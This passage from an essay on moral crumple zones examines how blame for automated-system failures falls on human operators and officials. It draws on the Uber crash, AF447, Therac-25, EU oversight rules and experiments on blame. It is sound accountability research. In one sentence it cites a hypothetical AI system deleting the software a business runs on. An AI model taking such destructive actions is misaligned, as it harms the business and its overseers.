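To say that blame is misplaced, one needs some idea of where it belongs. Operators in all three cases made mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. Her claim is that they took too much of the blame, but she gives no way to measure how much would have been right. One test would compare each party's share of control with its share of blame. An investigator could list the decisions that would probably have prevented the harm had they gone differently, and ask what each decision-maker knew, how long they had and whether they had the authority to choose otherwise. The investigator could then set these answers beside the consequences. For the Uber crash the comparison looks roughly like this:

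| Party | What it could have changed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Where she looked during the trip | Guilty plea and three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Braking design, the Volvo's safety features, number of operators, checks on their attention | No criminal charge; settlement with the family; suspension of testing in Arizona |
| State of Arizona | Whether companies needed approval before testing | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

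The shares of control don't add up to 100 percent, because Vasquez and Uber could probably each have prevented the death alone. Vasquez had enough control to deserve some blame. She was not looking at the road, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island looked at a gauge that misled them. But the division of blame is hard to defend, because she was the only one who faced criminal punishment, even though Uber made more of the decisions that mattered and had much longer to think about them.

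It also helps to ask what other people would have done in the same seat. If most trained operators would have failed too, the main fault lies with whoever designed the job. Polk's letter similarly recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The NTSB described the distraction as typical, which helps Vasquez here, but Uber checked its footage too rarely to know how many other operators behaved as she did.

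Air France crews had met the same icing in 2008 and 2009 and had survived to report it. This counts against the pilots of Flight 447, since other crews had coped, but it also means the airline had a warning.

On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeals court eventually convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). According to the court's summary of their faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), Airbus failed to rate the sensor problem as dangerous and was slow to warn airlines, and its cockpit display did not explain the failure to the crew. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made poor use of the earlier reports. The court rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

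The trade magazine Airways quoted the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which would leave the pilots with no responsibility. The court's summary is more measured and describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution. That fits the evidence better, since Elish herself thinks the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. The verdict may not stand, because a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to France's highest court. Still, the case suggests that blame first placed on operators can shift later, although here it took almost 17 years and the pilots had a union's support. The union, the SNPL, says in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it joined the proceedings and always objected to making the pilots solely responsible.

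Some safety researchers distrust operator error as an explanation altogether. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents can happen when every part of a system works as intended, and that investigators should generally assume operators acted in good faith on the information they had. This is sensible advice for preventing accidents, because a company can redesign its braking software more easily than it can make people pay attention for hours. It is less useful for deciding what somebody deserves. The prosecution's whole case was that Vasquez had neglected her job, and attributing an accident to the whole system can excuse executives as easily as drivers.

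### Accidental and designed crumple zones

Elish says that a person can become a crumple zone accidentally or intentionally. Three Mile Island looks accidental, since there is no sign that anyone made the instruments confusing in order to blame the operators. In an intentional crumple zone, managers would know that the human could not prevent the failure and would keep that person there to take responsibility for it.

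Intent is hard to establish without internal documents. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. This could make the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen, but it could also prompt the driver to check the next lane, so the proposal alone doesn't show that Tesla wanted to shift blame. It is easier to establish what a company knew. By 2016 Google's self-driving car programme had decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in a difficult moment. A company that knows this and relies on the handover anyway may not plan to blame the driver, but it can't claim the result was unforeseeable. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish advises regulators to consider people and software together, which would mean asking whether a safety driver's role is reasonable.

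### When blame disappears into the system

Operators do not always take the blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make it too easy for everybody to escape it. Elish draws on the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified:

- Many hands: the problem Bovens describes in public decisions also arises in building software.
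- Bugs: people treat software errors as inevitable, so no one has to answer for them.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the benefits of owning software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

Blaming an AI system's "autonomous behavior" is a newer form of scapegoating. An essay on AIhub argues that if an AI system deletes the software a business runs on, attributing the loss to its autonomy hides the decisions of the people who gave it the permissions to do so.

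The writer Dan Davies uses the term accountability sink for an arrangement that delegates a decision to a procedure, so that nobody can hold an individual responsible for it. Suppose a clerk tells a claimant that the computer has stopped her benefit and staff can't change the result. The clerk didn't make the decision, the manager followed the policy, and the people who wrote the policy never heard of the claimant. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, on backofmind, Davies says that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, while others arise because organisations make decisions on an industrial scale.

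Davies also doubts that every disaster has a single culprit. One can attribute the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to a contractor ignoring warnings about its rubber seals in cold weather, to poor communication between the contractor and NASA, to NASA's weaker rules for stopping a launch, or to the budget politics that pushed NASA to keep launching. These explanations can all be true at once, so an investigator who already has a culprit in mind can pick the one that fits.

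Agency laundering involves more deception. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of the people who teach it. The chair gives the decision to a committee whose members he or she knows to be against the subject, lets colleagues believe that the committee is neutral, and afterwards says that the committee decided. On their definition, a person launders agency when all of the following are true:

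1. The person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The person makes sure that another person, process or thing has a causal part in it.
3. The person presents that intermediary as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the task.
4. This obscures the person's own causal part.
5. As a result, the person fails to account properly for what happens.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair appoints a committee out of a commitment to democratic government, he or she owes colleagues an explanation only for appointing it, even if the committee's decision was predictable. The head of a benefits office could launder agency by choosing a program whose cut-off removes the claimants he or she already wanted gone, and then calling the results objective.

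Although agency laundering seems to push blame towards the machine rather than the human, a designed crumple zone can be a form of it, because Rubel and colleagues allow the intermediary to be a person. If the agency head assures the public that a trained official reviews every result, while knowing that the official has no time to do so, the official has the same role as the committee.

Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25, helps to predict where blame will go. In the mid-1980s, this computerised radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.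 A *New York Times* headline blamed a computer mistake, and the company faced numerous lawsuits. Nissenbaum still used the case as an example of many hands, because so many people were involved that it was hard to see what key individuals had done.

Blame is more likely to fall on the operator when the harm is sudden and public, the machine worked as designed, and one person was visibly at the controls and seems to have had a chance to prevent the harm. In the Uber case, television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Blame is more likely to move to the manufacturer when the harm comes to light slowly, the operator could hardly have noticed it, and investigators find a clear defect. When many people contributed to the defect, the public may have only a company or "the computer" to blame. These conditions are best treated as hypotheses, because they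 rest on a few famous accidents that Elish chose to illustrate her idea and on mainly American news coverage.

### From the cockpit to the office

Errors in benefits offices resemble the Therac-25 accidents more than cockpit accidents. A faulty program may underpay thousands of people over many months, and no video will show an official making the decisive mistake. Claimants see only their own letters, and the files look normal to the officials who handle them. Individual officials should therefore tend to escape blame, at least until a court, an auditor or a journalist compares the files. By then, so many officials may have signed wrong decisions that singling one out would look absurd.

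Bail and child protection are more like aviation, because a death can follow a single decision by a named official. The official may still escape blame, as the judge did when June Rodgers sued in New Jersey. A social worker with less legal protection and prestige might be easier to blame.

A safety driver may do nothing for hours and then have to react within seconds, while an official makes decisions all day and may have a few minutes for each, so the official is more likely to fail by routinely approving results than by panicking. Whether a few minutes are enough for real control depends on the job.

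Office records also make it easier to tell whether blame is misplaced. After a plane crash, investigators have to estimate what another crew would have done, but an agency can look up what its other officials did with similar files. If nearly all of them approved the program's mistakes, it would be arbitrary to punish the one whose case reached the newspapers, and an inquiry should look at whoever chose the program and set the workload. If most of them caught the mistakes and one official kept approving them, that official deserves more of the blame.

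## When does a human signature amount to real control?

An official has real control over a decision if they can notice that the software is wrong and change the result before it takes effect. A signature doesn't show that the official could do either. To judge whether it is fair to blame the person who signed, an inquiry needs to know how much time the official had, what was in the file and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the program.

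### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). For a government office they come down to five:

- Time: enough minutes per file to form a view of the case.
- Information: the records behind the output as well as the output itself.
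- Competence: the training to read those records and to know where the software tends to fail.
- Authority: the power to change the result.
- No penalty for departing: nothing to fear, openly or tacitly, from overriding the software.

An official who lacks any one of these may be unable to correct a mistake, however good the others are. A well-trained caseworker with full records can't correct much in ten seconds per file.

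Poland's job centres failed to meet several of the conditions for real control. Between 2014 and 2019 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on facts such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much help a person got. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and the program's display made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers in those offices had no real control over the category.

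The EDPS also says that overseers should have "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to prevent harm. An official may be able to correct a mistake but not bother to. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. People like this have control but use it badly, which is a reason to blame them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about the opposite case, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it.

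### Seventy-two seconds a file

Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. Suppose an official signs 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day. That is 480 minutes, or 72 seconds for each file, with no breaks. Suppose also that a proper check takes ten minutes, because the official has to read the claimant's records, compare them with what the program used and work out the right result. The official can then check 48 files, or 12 percent, and must sign the other 352 without checking them. If 20 of the day's outputs are wrong and the official picks files at random, the number of wrong ones the official can expect to meet is

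20 × 48/400 = 2.4.

Even an official who catches every error in the files they check will send out an average of 17.6 wrong decisions a day.

The official can barely change this by working harder, but the agency could change it by adding staff or choosing files better. Checking every file properly would take 4,000 minutes, so the agency would need nine officials instead of one. Alternatively, if a warning system picked out 48 files that contained half of the errors, the official could catch ten errors a day. But such warnings work best for problems somebody has foreseen. If a database wrongly shows that a claimant has no medical history, the program may assign high confidence to its wrong answer.

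Random checks are much better at revealing that a program has a problem. On about 93 percent of days, at least one of the 48 checked files would contain an error, and within a few weeks the official would have a fair idea of the error rate. That helps the agency fix the program, but it does little for claimants whose files nobody opened. The EDPS makes a similar point about sampling, which usually takes place after decisions have taken effect. It would therefore be fair to blame this official for finding errors week after week and telling nobody, but not for one bad decision among the 352 unchecked files.

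The ten-minute figure is an assumption. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver has committed an offence. For a simple check, 72 seconds may be plenty.

### What the rules require

Most official policies on human oversight say little about when a human signature amounts to real control. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that a human must keep discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

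The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators have rejected the literal reading, under which the rule stops applying as soon as a human presses a button. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22, and European data protection authorities want human involvement to be more than a token gesture.

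Many of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people who have already suffered harm to seek help, and that many won't know how.

Some policies emphasise discretion, such as a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Ten of the fourteen documents in this group concern American risk scores, including the one New Jersey uses. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they exercised their own discretion.

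None of the policies that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. Green finds three common elements: the human can disagree with the software, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the software's output. These roughly match authority, competence and information in the list above, but they leave out time and freedom from penalties, which the Polish advisers most obviously lacked.

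The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
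- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police and border authorities.

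Article 14 covers information, competence and authority well, but it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't stop a manager from punishing staff who override the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. Even if the provider puts a warning on the screen, the agency still decides how many files each official gets.

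*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which telling people about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up from the system. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify. The findings are compatible if warnings weaken the bias without removing it. Warnings also don't extend a 72-second review to ten minutes.

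The GDPR already applies, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet bind the providers of high-risk systems. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 explains, technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include eligibility for public benefits and many police uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, according to the transitional provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

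### Green's two objections

Green thinks that even well-drafted policies of this kind will disappoint, for two reasons. The first is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Some defer too much. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the real rate. Others override the software in the wrong cases, as most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. The usual remedies don't reliably help. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

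In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that underlies these findings. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine's work. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't rule out useful oversight. An official who predicts worse than the program on average may still know something decisive about a particular case, such as the hospital stay behind a missed appointment. Oversight helps if the official overrides the program only in such cases. Green doubts that people can be so selective. The evidence mostly supports him, although it also shows that how selective people can be depends on the job.

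Green also objects on political grounds that a promise of human oversight reassures people about software that an agency should have fixed or rejected, and moves accountability from those who chose the software to those who operate it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics attacked it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Green finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no point in using scores unless they change some sentences, and the court's reassurance depends on their not doing so.

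The clearest case of shifted blame is from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said that the detective and commanding officer had faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the vendors, not the detective, were behind its use in Detroit. Disciplining the detective, who controlled one arrest, doesn't settle the chief's responsibility, because he controlled whether officers would keep receiving matches that were nearly always wrong.

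Green's objections are partly independent. If officials caught most errors, the public's sense of security would be justified, but Green thinks agency leaders could still use the officials to avoid accountability for their own choices. He proposes that agencies publicly justify both the algorithm and the oversight before using either.

### What override rates can and can't reveal

One way to check whether officials control decisions is to count how often they depart from the software. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases, according to an external audit cited by the EDPS. The mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode their system far more often, especially when it recommended detention. For the Polish job centres, the EDPS explains why advisers seldom had a real chance to override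 the system but doesn't give a rate.

The agreement rate alone can't show whether the Spanish officers were rubber stamps or the American judges were in control. Some of the guidance in Green's survey nevertheless treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the software too often. Suppose that 20 of the 400 outputs in the earlier example are wrong, and that each decision is either yes or no. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 20, so the agreement rate is 95 percent and no wrong decisions go out. A reviewer who overrides 20 files at random has the same agreement rate, but on average corrects one error and creates 19 new ones. That leaves 38 wrong decisions, nearly twice the 20 that would go out with no review.

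A minimum quota for overrides would therefore be a bad idea, because it would push officials to change correct decisions to look independent. An agreement rate is more informative alongside an error rate. If an auditor found that VioGén was wrong in 20 percent of cases, officers who followed it in 95 percent of cases would be missing at least three-quarters of its errors.

Review times would help too. The EDPS insists that reviewers have enough time but reports no review times for VioGén or the Polish program. The length of the mid-Atlantic bail hearings is a poor guide to review time, because the judges had usually decided from the file beforehand. An agency could easily record how long each file stays open on an official's screen. If a file was open for only 15 seconds, the official can't have given it a ten-minute check, though a longer time wouldn't prove that the official had read it.

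Airports test their screeners more directly. Some X-ray machines insert pictures of fictional weapons among the real bags and record whether the screener notices. The EDPS recommends this technique for keeping overseers alert, but it is also a good way to measure control. A benefits agency could add invented files with known errors to its officials' queues, provided no real payment depended on them. The agency would then know, without waiting for a scandal, what share of errors its officials catch.

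### A faulty score in Pittsburgh

Something close to this test happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016, a program has used the county's records on the family to give the screener a risk score from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the program displays a mandatory flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

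The county later discovered some of the scores on the screen had been wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of real information, so a family with a long record could look like one with none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners saw and did, using 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017.

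The program influenced the screeners. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 65 percent of cases that would have deserved a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 77 percent. But they didn't simply obey it. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 70 percent higher than in cases with the same correct score and no fault, after adjustment for the kind of allegation, the screener and the time of year.

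That result is surprising, because one would expect a low score to make people investigate less or, at best, to make no difference. The fault probably wasn't random. It seems to have affected families who were in more danger than even the correct score indicated, and once the county had investigated them, it was also more likely to offer them services or reopen an old case. So the screeners may never have realised that the score was wrong. They probably saw serious warning signs elsewhere and acted on them, which was just as good for the children.

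The screeners had several advantages that the Polish advisers lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct records even when the program had read them as zeros. Many had done the job before the program existed and knew how to interpret the records themselves. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether screeners who had always worked with the score would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. Most of the displayed scores were also close to the correct ones, so few were completely misleading.

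Weaker evidence of deference comes from cases where the program displayed a mandatory flag by mistake. Screeners appeared to investigate these cases more often, and the investigations appeared less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the idea that having to ask a supervisor discourages people from disagreeing.

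The screeners also affected who was investigated. After the program arrived, they opened investigations in 62 percent of calls involving Black children and 53 percent of other calls. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. The smaller gap shows that the screeners were making decisions of their own, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

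This is good evidence against the strongest version of Green's first objection. It also raises a problem for his advice to repair or abandon a flawed algorithm instead of relying on overrides. The advice is sound for flaws an agency knows about, but Allegheny County didn't know about this one, and in the meantime its screeners were protecting some of the children whose scores were too low.

### When the error is in plain sight

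Even when the conditions are met, people may not correct the software. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The 5 was always wrong, because each teacher received work that deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

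The task was easy by design, because the teachers had a list of which of the five answers were correct and could work out the right mark themselves. They were qualified, they could enter any mark they liked, and nobody would punish them for disagreeing. Yet when the mark they were shown was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, their own marks were still off by 1.4 points on average, so they had removed only about half of the three-point error.

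The teachers did worse when the same harsh mark supposedly came from an AI system. The average distance rose to 1.6 points, and after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location, the difference between the labels was 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the teachers were nearly two points away under either label. The small difference between the labels in that case could easily have been due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

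It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues think strictness made the AI system seem more competent, but they asked the teachers about its competence only after the grading, so the teachers may have been justifying marks they had already given. Familiarity with technology didn't seem to protect teachers from the effect, which was clearest among younger teachers and those who rated their technical skills highly, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

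The teachers knew that no real pupil would suffer, and some might have taken more care with a real exam. On the other hand, an official in a busy office has to find the error first, without a list that points to it. In a benefits office, the closest thing to a harsh mark is a wrongly refused claim. If officials behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct a wrong refusal when it comes from software.

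An official who had ten minutes, the full records and the freedom to decide differently, but still signed an obvious mistake, had real control and deserves more blame than one who had 72 seconds. But if most qualified people leave much of an obvious error in place, as the experiment suggests, an agency that relies on them to catch the software's mistakes should expect to miss many and is responsible for those it misses.

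## Whom do people blame when an official used an algorithm?

If an agency relies on its officials to catch a program's mistakes, some mistakes will still get through, and the public will form a view about whose fault they are. Legal scholars and ethicists have made two predictions about an official whose decision turns out badly:

- Shielding: the official gets less blame for following an algorithm than for making the same decision alone.
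- Exposure: the official gets more blame for overriding an algorithm than for making the same decision alone.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote an example from the legal scholar Harry Surden in which a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score, and the defendant commits a crime. Critics can point to the precise score that the judge disregarded, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it as a justification. If overriding the algorithm attracts blame and following it deflects blame, officials who care about their reputations have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. Experiments with members of the public can test whether following the algorithm would protect officials from blame, but not whether officials expect it to.

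### A judge, an algorithm and a fatal accident

Ozer and colleagues used a vignette, a short story whose details vary between readers. A judge chooses between prison and probation for a repeat drunk driver. The judge always grants probation, and the driver always causes another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian. The seven versions differ only in the advice the judge receives. In one, the judge gets no advice. In the other six, the judge hears from an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice is either for probation, which the judge follows, or for prison, which the judge overrides. Each respondent read one version and rated how much blame each party deserved, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

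The researchers pooled two samples chosen to resemble the American population, 923 people from an online survey company and 1,842 from a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. They had registered both predictions as hypotheses before analysing the answers.

An algorithm's advice did not shield judges from blame. Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale, or 0.8 of a point. They also blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more, by about 6 percent, or half a point. When the algorithm had recommended probation, respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. Even a judge who had followed both the algorithm and the probation officer got about 5 percent more blame than a judge who decided alone. Whether the advice came from the algorithm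 or the probation officer made no significant difference.

The 6 percent rise is less important than it looks for a judge who already has a recommendation, because the judge can follow or override it but can't go back to having had no advice. Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between those two choices, though judges who overrode the recommendation were blamed slightly less in their data. If the public really reacts this way, a judge who wants only to avoid blame should pick whichever option is less likely to end badly. That is a reason to follow an accurate algorithm, even though following it wouldn't reduce the blame for a bad outcome.

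These effects were all small, differing from the judge with no advice by 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations, and the advice had no effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge. In March 2022 the researchers ran a second experiment with 1,423 new respondents and three versions: no advice, algorithm followed and algorithm overridden. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could easily have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference to the average respondent, which still counts against shielding because shielding requires blame to fall.

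Responses varied around the average depending on how far people trusted experts, which the researchers measured by asking about seven kinds of expert. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 percent more than the people with the least. Only the most trusting, who were a minority, blamed this judge more than a judge who had received no advice. An official who answers mainly to people who trust experts may therefore face more blame for overriding an algorithm than for deciding without one. A court's own administrators, who chose the tool and paid for it, might judge an override more harshly than voters would, though the experiment included no one in their role.

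The second experiment also suggests why following the algorithm did not excuse the judge. Respondents who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who thought this blamed the judge more. One of them wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about 66 percent of the effect of following the algorithm on blame. However, the experiment did not clearly show that effect, and two-thirds of it amounts to less than 2 percent of the scale. Respondents may also have blamed the judge first and found the reason afterwards. The explanation is still plausible, because people who think that judging is the judge's job would see deferring to a program as a failure to do it.

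The story covers only mistakes in which the judge is too lenient, so the experiment does not show whom people blame when an algorithm and a judge wrongly agree on detention.

### Sharing the work with a machine

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide responsibility when a human and an AI system work as a pair and nobody knows which of them went wrong. Their four experiments, with 1,801 people in total, concern a bank's lending team. Lending differs from public decisions because a bank employee holds no public office and a rejected applicant can try another bank, whereas a benefits claimant can't apply to another government. But a complaint that a team discriminated against applicants could just as easily arise in a benefits office.

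Each respondent read about a team of two that had made a mistake. One member was always human, either the respondent or an employee in the story. The other was a second human for half the respondents and an AI system for the rest. Respondents then divided responsibility between the two members with sliders from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the first human. These were the average scores:

| The team's mistake | Whose score | Paired with a human | Paired with an AI system | Difference |
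|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against applicants (302 people) | Respondent's own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsifying clients' finances (602 people, with the next row) | An employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| Putting wrong numbers on files | An employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Lending more than clients could repay (296 people) | Respondent's own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Discriminating against applicants (601 people, with the next row) | An employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
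| Discriminating against applicants | Respondent's own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

The human's share of the blame was 7 to 13 points higher when paired with an AI system than when paired with another person. (The paper's summary table lists the largest difference as 14 points, but its regression results fit 13.) The difference was about as large for misnumbered files as for falsified finances, so it does not seem to depend on how serious the harm is.

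Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see the AI system as less free to choose what it does. When they asked which team member acted more independently, respondents leaned much more strongly towards the human if the partner was an AI system. They estimate that this belief explains about 5 points of the 12-point shift in responsibility in that experiment. They also tested two rival explanations. People did not seem to be taking responsibility because an AI colleague threatened their sense of worth. They thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

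The evidence that autonomy explains the shift is weaker than the evidence for the shift. Respondents rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they could have been justifying an answer they had already given. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, although they found the shift in all four experiments.

If the explanation is right, a moral crumple zone could form without anyone planning it. People assume that the human beside the machine is free to disagree with it. Workloads and managers often kept client advisers in Poland's job centres from disagreeing, but a newspaper reader would not know that. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the shift might disappear or reverse if people were told that rules left the human no choice. They have not tested this, though we would learn the most about nominal overseers from that test.

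### Cases where advice did reduce blame

The strongest evidence that algorithms shield decision-makers from blame comes from scenarios about bias. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, gave people scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which the result suggested that the decision-maker was racially biased. People considered the decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision. The AI system reduced responsibility about as much as a human adviser did, even though people expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields.

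This conflicts with the drunk-driving experiment, where advice from either source did not reduce blame for the judge. The results may differ because the kind of wrongdoing differs. If a judge treats Black defendants more harshly without any advice, prejudice is an obvious explanation. If a program recommended the same treatment, the judge may simply have trusted it, and that innocent motive is a good defence against a charge of prejudice. In the drunk-driving story, the judge is blamed for misjudging a dangerous driver, not for having a bad motive, and receiving advice does little to excuse the mistake.

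An experiment with real money fits this interpretation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity got 40. Some first read advice from a person or the language model GPT-4 recommending one of the options. Then 633 Americans judged these choices and could spend their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. The researchers converted points to cash at £4 per hundred and carried out the punishments chosen by a random tenth of the judges.

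Someone who chose selfishly without advice lost 16 points on average, worth about 65 pence. The average loss was 13 points after selfish advice and 18 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Both predictions therefore held, though the effects were modest, for a choice that was wrong because of its motive. Whether the adviser was GPT-4 or a person made no difference to the punishment. Each judge also saw every combination of advice and choice, whereas the respondents who read about the drunk driver saw only one version. Seeing every combination may have encouraged the judges to make distinctions they would not have made about a single case.

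These choices differ from public decisions because a benefits official who wrongly refuses a claim does not pocket the money. An official who wants to get rid of certain claimants is a closer match. The results suggest that such an official could look better than they deserve if a program recommends refusing those claimants.

### Blame for agencies and developers

People may also blame the public body the official works for. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public body. Respondents held the body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. They assigned more responsibility to a body that had developed the algorithm in-house than to one that had got it from outside. Agency heads who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason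 to buy algorithms rather than develop them in-house, although the agency chooses to use the algorithm in either case.

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens for *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* and found that people blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. This differs from the result of the Dutch experiment, which was about discrimination. The country may explain the difference, but so may the kind of harm, since people may be readier to excuse a mistake than unfair treatment.

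People could also hold an agency responsible but be less angry with it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. If anger is what makes people complain to a legislator or join a protest, the Dutch respondents might agree that an agency is fully responsible and still do less about it.

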